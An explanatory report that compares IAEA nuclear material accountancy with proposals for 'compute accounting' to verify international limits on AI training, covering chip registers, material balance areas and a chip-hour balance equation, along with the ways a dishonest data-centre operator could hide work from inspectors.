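# Nuclear material accountancy as a model for auditing AI computing

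## Nuclear accounting and the proposal to audit AI computing

Nuclear material accountancy is the practice of keeping, reporting and independently checking accounts of nuclear material in defined areas over defined periods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, relies on it to find out whether plutonium or uranium has gone missing from civilian plants. Its inspectors compare the amount that should be present according to the accounts with the amount measured. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the two figures never agree exactly, so much of the method deals with deciding when a gap is cause for concern.

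Some researchers propose a similar check for artificial intelligence (AI), called compute accounting. It would compare the computing that a set of AI chips could have done with the uses that the operator has declared and an inspector has verified. The aim is to show that nobody has used a known data centre for large-scale work that an agreement forbids, such as training a model above an agreed size. This only partly resembles nuclear accounting, because an inspector can weigh the same plutonium again next year but can't measure a computation again after it has finished.

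### Why inspectors follow the material

Getting the material for a nuclear weapon is much harder than designing and assembling one, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. But civilian nuclear power depends on the same materials and much of the same equipment. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can be rearranged to enrich it far enough for a bomb. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, which can be used in a weapon once a plant separates it from the spent fuel. Because a country with nuclear power has some of these materials and equipment, it has to prove its good faith by showing where they are.

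The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). It legally obliges every other party not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's verification measures, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

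*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known in the field as INFCIRC/153, lists what the agency's agreement with each state should contain. Paragraph 28 sets the objective as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. (A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, 8 kg for plutonium.) Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the agency's central tool, complemented by containment and surveillance measures such as seals and cameras. Paragraph 30 requires the agency to conclude its work by stating the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area over each period, with the limits of accuracy.

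Paragraph 28 covers diversion to weapons and also diversion "for purposes unknown". The IAEA (1985) explains in a booklet that, because of this wording, the agency does not have to establish what became of the missing material or whether anyone made a weapon from it, so an unexplained shortfall is enough for a finding. An inspector of data centres would want the same freedom, since it is much easier to show that some computing is missing from the accounts than to show which model it trained.

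### Operator, state, agency

Three parties share the work. The plant operator keeps the accounts. It divides the plant into areas, records every transfer between them, and periodically stops to measure the material present. It then closes the balance for the period, calculates the material unaccounted for (book inventory minus physical inventory), and tests whether measurement error alone could explain the difference.

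INFCIRC/153 requires each government to maintain a national system of accounting and control. The state uses the operators' records to prepare reports for the agency, one kind for each change in the inventory and another for the balance after each physical stocktaking. The national authority also checks its operators and arranges access for inspectors.

To verify the state's accounting, the agency keeps a parallel set of accounts and audits the plant's records and the state's reports against it. Its inspectors count items, examine seals, measure material on the spot and send samples to a laboratory. Under the template, the agency should make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating it, but must also take its own measurements. Inspectors do not recount everything. In 1982, according to the IAEA booklet, the agreements in force would have allowed about 43,000 person-days of routine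 inspection a year, and the agency and the states had settled on about a quarter of that.

The booklet describes the agency as an "objective international auditor" and distinguishes auditing from accusation. It compares inspection to airport security, which treats every bag as if it might contain something prohibited, without suspecting any particular passenger. Most anomalies have innocent causes, such as a recording error. If one does not, or if the agency cannot verify the absence of diversion, the matter goes to its Board of Governors and possibly to the United Nations Security Council. States then decide how to respond.

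INFCIRC/153 also limits what the agency may learn. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial and industrial secrets. It must also be ready to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of taking a copy away. AI companies guard their models at least as closely, so they would demand the same limits on any inspector of computing.

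### Chips, training and inference

The AI models discussed here are very large collections of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at each step. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Developers also run many experiments before a training run and refine the model after it. Nearly all of this work is done on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved. The same chip can train a model one week and run inference for customers the next, and some scientific and graphics work also uses these chips.

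*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described data centres with tens of thousands of such chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) said that development at the leading edge used on the order of hundreds of thousands, with a single project often lasting months. There are two common ways to measure the work. One is to count chip-hours, each being one chip used for one hour, which is also how the industry bills its customers. The other is to count individual arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is usually given as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP).

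Computing became a target for rules partly because the amount used is related to what regulators care about. Heim and colleagues argue that new capabilities and their risks are likely to appear first in models that take a great deal of computing to train. For inference, the amount of computing rises with the number of copies of a model in use and the speed at which they run. Few customers use computing on a large scale, so a rule can target those that do without affecting others.

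The other reason for counting chips is that they are easier to track than the alternatives. Baker and colleagues note that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that anyone could hide them. Chips are more specific to AI than electricity and harder to hide than data or algorithms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that chips come through a narrow supply chain which governments could monitor. Uranium has similar advantages for inspectors.

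Computing is only a loose parallel to nuclear material, because a given mass of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, while better chips and algorithms make a given model cheaper to train every year. Baker and colleagues concede that, for this reason, no limit on computing could hold indefinitely, and that a rule such as "fewer than X operations" may miss the harm it is meant to prevent. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while other defences catch up.

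### Two meanings of compute accounting

The term has had two meanings, and the difference matters for the nuclear comparison. Heim and colleagues introduced it for techniques that estimate how much computing a customer has used on a particular cluster of chips. They were interested in cloud companies, which rent out chips and might help governments enforce rules on AI. Such a company knows from its billing records how many chips a customer had and for how long, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. The customer may have used this for one large training run, several small ones or serving a finished model. Even if the company doesn't know which, no single job can have used more than the total. A customer whose total stays below a reporting threshold therefore cannot have crossed it with a run on that cluster.

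Baker and colleagues go further, proposing to compare sources of computing with uses of computing and see whether the uses legitimately account for the sources. They note in a footnote that this departs from the earlier usage. Heim and colleagues' estimate resembles a meter reading, while Baker and colleagues' proposal is more like reconciling the meter with receipts that somebody has checked. Only the reconciliation has two sides that can fail to match, as book and physical inventory can. From here on, "compute accounting" refers to this reconciliation.

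### The argument from what is left over

An inspector can rule out a large forbidden run by elimination, without searching for it. Suppose the inspector knows how much computing the chips in a data centre could have done over some period, and can verify what most of it was used for. The remainder is the most that could have been used for anything secret. If it is too small for a large forbidden run, then no such run took place there during that period.

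A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips offers 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified uses cover 95 per cent of them, 360,000 chip-hours remain, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. A forbidden training run that needs 2,000 such chips for 90 days takes 4.32 million chip-hours, so the operator would need a year to hide it in the unverified 5 per cent. At a centre ten times the size, the same 5 per cent would be enough in about five weeks. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence until somebody has specified how large a run matters and over what period.

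Scher and Thiergart describe the procedure from the operator's side. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier checks the registry, for example by rerunning some of the recorded work in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this last step "non-trivial" for most methods of checking. They also worry about distributed training, in which several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, work together on one model. They conclude that even fairly small data centres might need monitoring to catch violations by a determined government.

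The argument also leans on things that no balance can establish. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- confirming that declared work took place as declared;
- confirming that it complied with the rules;
- ruling out large undeclared uses of known data centres;
- ruling out hidden data centres.

Compute accounting addresses only the third task. If the declarations are false, the receipts are worthless, and if there is a secret cluster elsewhere, a perfect balance at the known one will not reveal it. Nuclear safeguards have also had trouble with undeclared plants. A cheat will target the weakest check, so the scheme is only about as strong as that check. Someone could also combine a small amount of hidden work at a declared site with a small amount at a secret one. To leave a margin for this, Baker and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for each task, perhaps half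 the overall limit.

### Where the nuclear comparison came from

Mauricio Baker, the lead author of that paper, had drawn the nuclear comparison two years earlier, while at Stanford University. Other writers had already used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI, but Baker found no earlier work that looked closely at verification. He wanted to judge how hard it would be to verify a treaty on AI and to find out what preparations would make it easier. He examined non-proliferation treaties, the arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests.

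The similarities he relied on are mostly political. In both fields, inspectors must deal with companies as well as governments, protect secrets, contend with well-funded opponents and track, across a whole country, items that have both peaceful and military uses. One difference he named is that states seemed less willing to pay for verification when AI ranked low among their security concerns. He concluded that the foreseeable difficulties would be reduced to a level nuclear arms control has coped with if inspectors could examine hardware without exposing what runs on it, and if states started with an incomplete system that they could extend later.

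That claim is about whether states could accept inspection and make it work. It does not show that the arithmetic of a nuclear balance suits computing. Baker's 2023 study proposes accounts of chips, their location and their integrity, and chips in a rack can be counted much like fuel assemblies. To account for what the chips do, he looked to mechanisms built onto them. The 2025 paper adapted an IAEA framework and applied the idea of an account to the work the chips had done, and the analogy needs testing at this step.

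### The position in December 2026

No law, treaty or pilot programme appears to require a balance of this kind. The closest rules require only single figures, and a figure for one model does not show what the rest of the data centre was doing. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 was meant to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, as Heim and colleagues describe, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computing used to train a model to help decide which models are subject to extra requirements.

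There has been some practical work on related problems. Baker and colleagues cite a pilot that the British government's AI Security Institute ran with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model while keeping both sides' information confidential. Such a test can help determine whether a declared model is acceptable, but not whether the declarations are complete. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could certify that a model's training stayed under a computing limit without revealing the exact amount used. They expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies in their plan did not yet exist or had not faced serious attack, and Scher and Thiergart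 thought most of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research.

AI companies may have evaluators on site before they have monitoring instruments. By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of them law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer that month. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called for evaluators inside the leading laboratories and for a government power to block risky training.

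Resident evaluators would mainly assess models and risks, not account for computing. But they would have more access than anyone outside the company has now, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. An evaluator with the power to block training would also have a reason to ask for the computing accounts, because somebody would have to check that the blocked run had not gone ahead on other chips.

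## What is counted, and within which boundaries

The IAEA inspects item facilities and bulk handling facilities differently. In an item facility, such as a fuel store or most reactors, all the nuclear material stays inside separate objects that nobody alters while they are there. Inspectors count the objects, check their identities and confirm that they are intact. In a bulk handling facility, such as a plant that enriches uranium, makes fuel or separates plutonium, the material moves through the plant as gas, liquid or powder, so inspectors have to measure how much there is.

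A gap in the accounts means different things at item facilities and bulk facilities. At an item facility, such as a fuel store, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. If the books list 400 fuel assemblies and an inspector finds 399, measurement error can't explain the difference, which points to a mistake or a loss that somebody has to investigate. At a bulk facility, the IAEA expects some MUF because measurements are never exact and processing leaves residues in equipment. MUF can also be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material.

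AI chips are items, because each one stays in one piece, can carry a serial number, and is either in the building or not. Their use is more like bulk material. How much work a chip does in an hour depends on the software, memory and cooling, and any measurement of it will have some error. A data centre therefore needs one account for its chips and another for their use. Even one missing chip needs an explanation, but measurement error means the account of use will never balance exactly. Some nuclear plants already work this way, with separate areas for storing and assembling finished fuel items and for processing loose material.

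The chip account has to come first, because the inspector calculates the available chip-hours from it. A hundred unlisted chips in a server hall would provide 72,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The account of use could still balance if the books omitted both the chips and their work.

A working reactor is perhaps the closest nuclear parallel. Its fuel assemblies are counted as items, but their contents change as the reactor burns uranium and makes plutonium. The operator calculates the amount of new plutonium from the heat the reactor has produced, without opening the assemblies to weigh it, and enters the result in the books. An inspector who estimated a chip's work from its electricity use would be using much the same method. But while the amount of plutonium made per unit of heat depends on physics and fuel design, the amount of arithmetic done per unit of electricity also depends on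 software, which the operator can change overnight.

### A register of chips

In an appendix to his 2023 study, Baker described how inspectors could check a chip account. He offered it as evidence that suitable methods exist, explicitly not as a policy suggestion. The scheme assumes a treaty under which every leading AI chip has a unique identifier. Each state would keep an international body informed of where its chips and chip-making machines are. Chips of data-centre quality would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and plants that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time.

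To check a data centre, an inspector would choose identifiers at random from the declared list, and the operator would have to produce those chips. This works well if many chips are missing. If 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 50 are missing, a sample of that size will probably include none, and the inspector would need to check about 580 chips for the same chance. Baker was concerned with very large numbers of chips, so he could accept this weakness.

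An operator might claim that whichever chip the inspector asked for had left the day before. Baker proposes a minimum holding period between receiving a chip and shipping it, so that enough of the listed chips would be available for inspection.

Sampling from a list can't reveal chips that are missing from it. Inspectors would therefore also count the chips in the server rooms, read some of their identifiers and search rooms that supposedly contain none. Other inspectors would watch the exits in case staff moved chips out of a room before it was inspected. At chip factories, instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials and monitoring at the gates would help show whether anyone was making more chips than the register listed. Inspectors would watch the destruction of old chips, unless the rules required owners to store them until they were obsolete.

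Counting also cannot show whether a chip still works as its designers intended. A chip altered so that its built-in meter reads low will still pass a count, so Baker would have inspectors examine a random sample for tampering. Nuclear inspectors similarly check that a fuel assembly is intact as well as present.

A chip register could improve on nuclear practice by giving every item a globally unique identifier from the start. The name of a nuclear material batch need only be unique within its own accounting area, and operators may change it. *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014) proposed a uniform global system of identifiers for nuclear items, along with daily book inventories at every facility. Both would be easier to introduce for chips, since manufacturers can number them before they leave the factory and a register of numbered objects is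 simple to update.

The register would be nearly enough to verify some rules. If an agreement only limited how much computing power a state could own, then, as Baker and colleagues point out, nobody would need to know what the chips were doing. The inspector would check the declared holdings and look for hidden data centres. But a rule about training certain models depends on how the chips are used, which even a perfect register would not show.

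### Chip-hours and two kinds of operation

The chip-hour is the easiest unit for an inspector to check, because a chip at work draws power and gives off heat. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the equipment that distributes power to each server, backed by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. But a chip-hour measures time, not work. Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak rate that a workload achieves, can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. Two operators could therefore report the same number of chip-hours even if one had done ninety times as much arithmetic as the other.

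An inspector could try to count the arithmetic directly as hardware operations, which are all the steps the chip carries out, whatever their purpose. From outside the chip, the inspector would have to infer them from power use, which also depends on the type of arithmetic, the traffic to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Baker and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 model, during which throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

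Baker and colleagues add that the measurements may be consistent with more than one number of operations: one if the chip was training a model, and another if it was running inference. A dishonest operator could exploit this. Suppose that one server could have done 100 units of work on task A or 200 on task B, and that a second could have done 200 on A or 100 on B. The operator declares the 100-unit option for each server, having done 200 on each, so half the work goes unreported. Baker and colleagues would reject such a declaration, because an honest operator has little reason to give each server the task at which it is worse. A counter inside the chip would avoid the guesswork, provided the inspector could trust the chip.

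The third candidate is the model operation, which is an operation that the declared workload needs, with each one counted once. Somebody who knows the model's design and the amount of data can calculate the total without a meter, but the result is only as accurate as the declaration it relies on. Of the three units, this is probably the closest to what a limit on training is meant to restrict.

Engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the share of the chip's peak rate used by all its operations. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) excludes repeated operations. The two differ mostly because of a technique called recomputation. In each training step, data passes forward through the model's layers and produces intermediate results. The chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust the weights, which requires the same intermediate results.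 Storing them all would take a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips calculate them again.

Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because some operations are recomputed. If each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, with a hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) of 60 per cent and a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 40 per cent, the run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The declared FLOP, the performed FLOP and the chip-hours all correctly describe the same job, but an account that mixed them up would be worthless.

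The inspector, though, sees only that a third of the operations do not appear in the declared total. Recomputation may account for all of them, but Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could exploit such a gap for illicit work. The operator may have trained the declared model without recomputation and used the other 5 × 10^24 operations to train a secret model half its size, and the hardware total would be the same. Baker and colleagues discuss one response, a cap on the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest cap would forbid recomputation altogether and make training considerably less efficient. A looser cap would let an operator who needs less recomputation than the rules allow use the difference for illicit work. Inference does not normally involve recomputation, so the problem is largely confined to training.

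Nuclear accountants have a comparable difficulty with uranium, because a bomb depends on the fissile part, which can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, therefore requires two figures for enriched uranium, the grams of total uranium and the grams of the fissile isotopes uranium-235 and uranium-233. If somebody replaced 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent with 100 kg of natural uranium, which is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the total weight would still balance, but the fissile account would be short by more than 19 kg.

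An account of computing should probably record two figures as well. Chip-hours would correspond to total weight, which is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, and model operations would correspond to fissile content. If the account recorded only chip-hours, an operator could pad every declared job until the hours were used up. If it recorded only model operations, the inspector would have nothing to compare the operator's declared work against. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a uranium sample without relying on the operator's word, but it can't measure how many model operations were in a chip-hour, so the inspector has to find out what the workload was.

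Accountancy also needs a common unit for adding unlike things together. The IAEA converts different materials into effective kilograms, which it uses, for example, to decide which sites count as facilities. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kg at 20 per cent is also one effective kilogram. A chip register could weight each model of chip by its peak rate in the same way. The IAEA's formula dates from 1972 and still works because the properties of isotopes don't change, but a chip register would need new weights for every generation of chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that an inspector might not be able to trust the manufacturer's stated peak rate, since the manufacturer could be colluding with the operator.

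### Where one account ends and another begins

A material balance has to be calculated for a defined area, which INFCIRC/153 calls a material balance area. It can be inside or outside a facility, but it must be possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer in or out and, when necessary, the physical inventory inside it, by specified procedures. A key measurement point is a place where the material is in a form that can be measured to establish flow or inventory, such as an input, an output or a store.

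The boundary of a material balance area determines what the operator has to report. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, the operator records material that crosses the boundary as an inventory change but does not report movements within it. Most nuclear facilities form a single area. Large and complicated ones, such as reprocessing plants, often need several.

Paragraph 46(b) of INFCIRC/153 lists four criteria for drawing the boundaries:

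- The size of an area should be related to the accuracy of the balance. An error of 1 per cent is a larger weight of plutonium in a larger area.
- The agency should take advantage of containment and surveillance, such as walls, seals and cameras, to help ensure that no flow escapes measurement. Inspectors can then concentrate on the key measurement points.
- The agency may combine several areas into one for its own accounts, even across distinct sites, if this is consistent with its verification requirements.
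- If the state asks, a special area may surround a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.

The definition is easy to apply to chips, which physically enter and leave a building, but harder to apply to chip-hours, which accumulate inside the building for as long as the chips are there. Chips, electricity and data cross the boundary, so the natural key measurement points are the loading bay, the power supply and the network links. The links matter because chips inside the area may be working on the same job as chips elsewhere.

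The smallest practical area might be a rack, a cabinet that holds several servers. Measuring close to the chips reduces error, because a meter for the whole building also records the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. But it takes many more meters, and a large training job constantly sends data between racks, so nearly everything of interest would cross a boundary.

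A rack or similar group of chips makes a much better area if something restricts that traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe pods of perhaps 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow links can carry the text that goes into and out of a model during inference, but not the much larger flow of adjustments that chips exchange when they train a model together. The boundary would then be a form of containment. An inspector who had confirmed the wiring would know, without seeing any code, that the pod could not be contributing efficiently to a large training run. However, such limits could also prevent permitted work with images or video, and new training methods might one day work over slower links.

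For most purposes, the building looks like the best boundary. It has walls and a limited number of entrances and power lines, and it can contain the internal traffic of a large computing job. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a rough total, although inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

A campus of several buildings is harder to judge. Combining the buildings puts a job that runs across all of them inside one account, which the third criterion would allow. But it also makes the tolerated gap larger, since 5 per cent of the use of ten equal buildings is half the use of one. That whole gap could be in a single building while the campus as a whole stayed within the 5 per cent tolerance. The operator should probably keep a separate balance for each building even if the inspector also draws up a combined one.

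A cloud customer's rented share of a data centre makes a poor area. It has no walls, and its chips may be part of another customer's share an hour later. The provider's billing records are enough to meet the first condition in the definition, but seals and cameras cannot separate one customer's work from another's on shared equipment, and one developer could rent under several names. It would be more sensible to treat the building as the area and the customers as entries in its books.

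The special area around a sensitive step ought to appeal to AI companies. In a nuclear plant, an inspector can measure the material entering and leaving such an area, and can still insist on an inventory when necessary. But in computing, an inspector can't tell from a file leaving the area how much work went into it. Without some other check, the inspector would have to count every chip-hour inside as unverified, so the area would have to be small. The forbidden run in the earlier example needs 4.32 million chip-hours, which would take 900 days in a special area of 200 chips and 90 days in one of 2,000.

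### Work and chips that cross the line

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and two sites each contribute 6 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model. Both operators declare their work truthfully and both accounts balance, but the run totals 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the limit even though neither site's share does.

When nuclear material moves from one area to another, the shipper and the receiver both measure it. The shipper/receiver difference is the shipper's stated quantity minus the receiver's measured quantity. If the shipper states 100 kg for a drum of uranium oxide and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg. Under the IAEA's rules, the receiver first records the shipper's figure, then enters the difference as an adjustment dated the day of the new measurement. Accountants also add up the differences over several periods, which should make it harder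 to hide a series of small losses in transit.

The two sites in the example exchange intermediate results, which the receiving site cannot weigh as it could nuclear material. Both sites could count the bytes, and a mismatch would be worth investigating, but the count does not show how many operations produced the data. For that, the receiving site would have to rely on a record sent with the data.

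Petrie and colleagues propose such a record for chips fitted with their secure second processor. The processor would track how much computation went into each intermediate result and attach a verifiable receipt to that result. Someone could then follow the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the operations for the whole model, wherever they took place.

Adding up receipts can count the same work twice. Suppose site A sends site B a result that took 3 units of work, and site B puts in 2 more and returns the combined result with a receipt for 5. If site A then adds its own 3 to the 5, it gets 8, although the sites have done only 5 units between them. Each receipt must therefore list the sources of the operations as well as their number. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a log covering a million separate sources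 would take up roughly 30 megabytes, and intermediate chips could summarise groups of entries. The difficulty is making the processors secure enough that both parties believe the receipts, not storing the records.

A developer could also split a run over time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a developer that presents successive training runs as unrelated projects when each one continues the last. Geographic boundaries would not help detect this. In nuclear accounting, when an operator turns one batch into another without moving the material, the operator records a decrease in the old batch and a matching increase in the new one. A computing account would need a similar entry whenever a job starts from a model that an earlier job produced, so that the new job's total includes the operations already used for that model.

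Until trustworthy receipts exist, the alternative is to combine the two sites into one area, as paragraph 46(b) permits. This helps only if the inspector already knows that the sites work together. Monitoring the links between data centres might show whether they do, which is another reason to treat those links as key measurement points.

Moving chips in the middle of an accounting period is a simpler problem. Suppose 1,000 chips leave one data centre at the end of the tenth day of a 30-day month and start work at another at the start of the fifteenth. The first site accounts for 240,000 chip-hours and the second for 384,000. The other 96,000 belong to the four days in between, when the chips were supposedly in transit. If they spent those days running somewhere else, neither site's account would show it. Baker's scheme therefore limits the time in transit and adds cameras and location trackers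 to the vehicles. The register can confirm that the same 1,000 identifiers left one building and reached the other, so the two counts should match exactly.

Two further rules in INFCIRC/153 could be copied. For international transfers, the states must arrange the point at which responsibility passes between them, so that one of them is always responsible for the material. An exporting state must also notify the agency in advance of any shipment larger than one effective kilogram, or of smaller shipments to the same state within three months that together exceed that amount. The second rule prevents a state from avoiding notice by splitting up a large shipment, which would be even easier to do with chips.

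Small holders, such as a university department, a hospital or a start-up with a few dozen chips, are the remaining awkward case. Nuclear safeguards have a category for places that customarily use one effective kilogram of material or less. A state can group many of them into a single catch-all material balance area, in which each location often serves as a key measurement point. Little information is required about each, mainly the user's name and address, the use of the material and the procedures for accounting for it. A catch-all area for chips could work the same way, with a national authority keeping one register for all the small holders and inspectors visiting a sample.

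States can also ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards. The limits apply to the state as a whole rather than to each holder. The standard limit for plutonium and enriched uranium together is 1 kg, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so someone who collected all the exempt plutonium in a country would have at most an eighth of that amount.

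An exemption for chips would need a national ceiling too, and setting it would be harder. Plutonium has to be gathered in one place before it can be used, but chips in different places can work together over a network, even if slow links make them less efficient. Two hundred holders with 25 chips each have 5,000 chips in total, which at full efficiency could complete the 4.32-million-chip-hour run in 36 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore think it may be difficult to exempt even data centres with only hundreds of chips. The ceiling would depend on the size of run that the agreement forbids. If the run needs 100,000 chips, the nuclear proportion of one eighth would leave 12,500 exempt chips for the whole country. If it needs 2,000, the ceiling would be 250, which a few university departments could use up.

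## The balance equation and its counterpart for computing

Once an area has a boundary and its contents have a unit, the operator can close its balance. Operators do this for each material balance period, which is the time between two physical stocktakings. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry based on the IAEA's, has the usual formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

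PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period and PE is the physical inventory at the end. X is the sum of the increases during the period, and Y is the sum of the decreases. The terms in brackets give the book inventory.

### What goes into the nuclear balance

The IAEA defines a physical inventory as the sum of all measured or derived estimates of the material on hand. The operator has to estimate some of it because material stays in pipes, filters and other equipment after a plant shuts down. The operator cleans out as much of this hold-up as possible and estimates the rest using models of the equipment, which is less accurate than a normal measurement. PE then becomes PB for the next period, so each new balance starts from what the operator found rather than from the book figure.

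Most increases (X) are deliveries, and most decreases (Y) are shipments. X also includes plutonium made in a reactor, and Y includes material that nuclear reactions or radioactive decay have turned into something else. Measured waste and losses the operator already knows about, such as a spill or a theft, also count as decreases. Once the operator records a theft, the book inventory falls by the stolen amount, and the theft no longer contributes to MUF. INFCIRC/153 requires operators to keep a record of how they established the cause and size of any accidental loss, which makes it harder to pass off a diversion as a spill.

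The statistical volume of the IAEA's safeguards manual (1982) uses the example of a simplified reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. During one period, the plant takes in 40 batches containing about 10 kg of plutonium each. It produces 18 batches of product containing about 22 kg each and 16 batches of waste containing about 0.25 kg each. The nominal input of 400 kg equals the nominal output of 396 kg in product and 4 kg in waste.

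Real measurements would not match so neatly. Suppose the operator starts with 1.5 kg in the process vessels and measures 400.6 kg of deliveries, 395.9 kg of product and 3.8 kg of waste. The book inventory is 1.5 + 400.6 − 395.9 − 3.8 = 2.4 kg. If the operator then cleans out the plant and finds 1.3 kg, MUF is 2.4 − 1.3 = 1.1 kg.

That figure has several possible explanations. The IAEA distinguishes between the true MUF, which is the amount actually unaccounted for, and the observed MUF, which also contains measurement error. The true MUF can include material in places nobody measured, losses in processing, mistakes in the records and diverted plutonium, and the balance doesn't show how much each contributes.

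An advantage of the balance, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, is that it requires no assumption about how material might leave. Whether someone takes plutonium from a tank, a drum of product or a waste container, the total falls by the amount taken. A balance of computing could likewise show a data-centre inspector that chip-hours were missing, whatever forbidden work had used them.

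### The equation for chip-hours

Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting without setting out a balance term by term as the nuclear formula does. The following equation is this report's own construction from those sources:

Unaccounted chip-hours = available chip-hours − measured idle time − verified declared use

Available chip-hours replace X, and idle time and verified use replace Y. PB and PE drop out because nobody can store a chip-hour.

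Consider a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, over a period of 90 days. When the chips are working, they achieve 40 per cent of that peak. Its balance might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 216 million | Chip register: 100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days |
| Measured idle time | 20 million | Electricity meters |
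| Verified declared use | 190 million | Operator's records, after the inspector's checks |
| Unaccounted | 6 million | Subtraction |

The remaining 6 million chip-hours are just under 3 per cent of the total, equivalent to about 2,800 chips working for the whole 90 days. The inspector converts them into operations by multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour, 10^15 operations per second and 0.4, which gives about 8.6 × 10^24 operations.

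Broken chips should probably stay in the count of available hours, with their downtime recorded as idle if the meters confirm it. If the inspector removed them on the operator's word alone, the operator would have fewer hours to explain and could use the supposedly broken chips in secret.

A chip that is switched on draws some power even when it does nothing, so the inspector has to choose a power level below which a chip counts as idle. An operator might exploit this threshold by running chips very slowly. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's power use rises faster than its clock speed, so a slower chip can do more arithmetic per unit of energy used for calculation. If the chips at the example site had secretly worked at 5 per cent of their peak rate during the 20 million hours counted as idle, they would have done 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is more than 40 per cent of what the unaccounted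 hours could provide, and none of it would appear in the balance.

An operator who knew when the inspector would read the meters could slow the chips down beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest reading the meters at random times, or so often that this would be impractical. They would also compare the metered power with the building's cooling equipment and heat output. To protect the operator's secrets, inspectors would follow IAEA practice and read the logs on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could open a random sample of the meters to check that they only measure power.

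The third entry includes only work that the inspector has verified. Even an operator that truthfully declared 196 million chip-hours would have 6 million unaccounted for if the inspector could verify only 190 million. This can happen because some jobs crash and leave no usable record, and because some customers choose a service that doesn't keep their data, so there may be nothing to check later.

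Work other than AI is another innocent source of unaccounted hours, because the inspector's checks are mostly designed for AI models. A climate simulation that used 3 million chip-hours would make up half of the remainder. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other kinds of chip, or doing the same task with a neural network so that the usual checks apply. The inspector could also use a check designed for that type of work, try to confirm from the code or the movement of data that it was not AI, or inspect it openly if it was not sensitive. Moving the work may be easy for a company that mainly trains AI models, but a national laboratory that bought its chips for simulations would need one of the other solutions.

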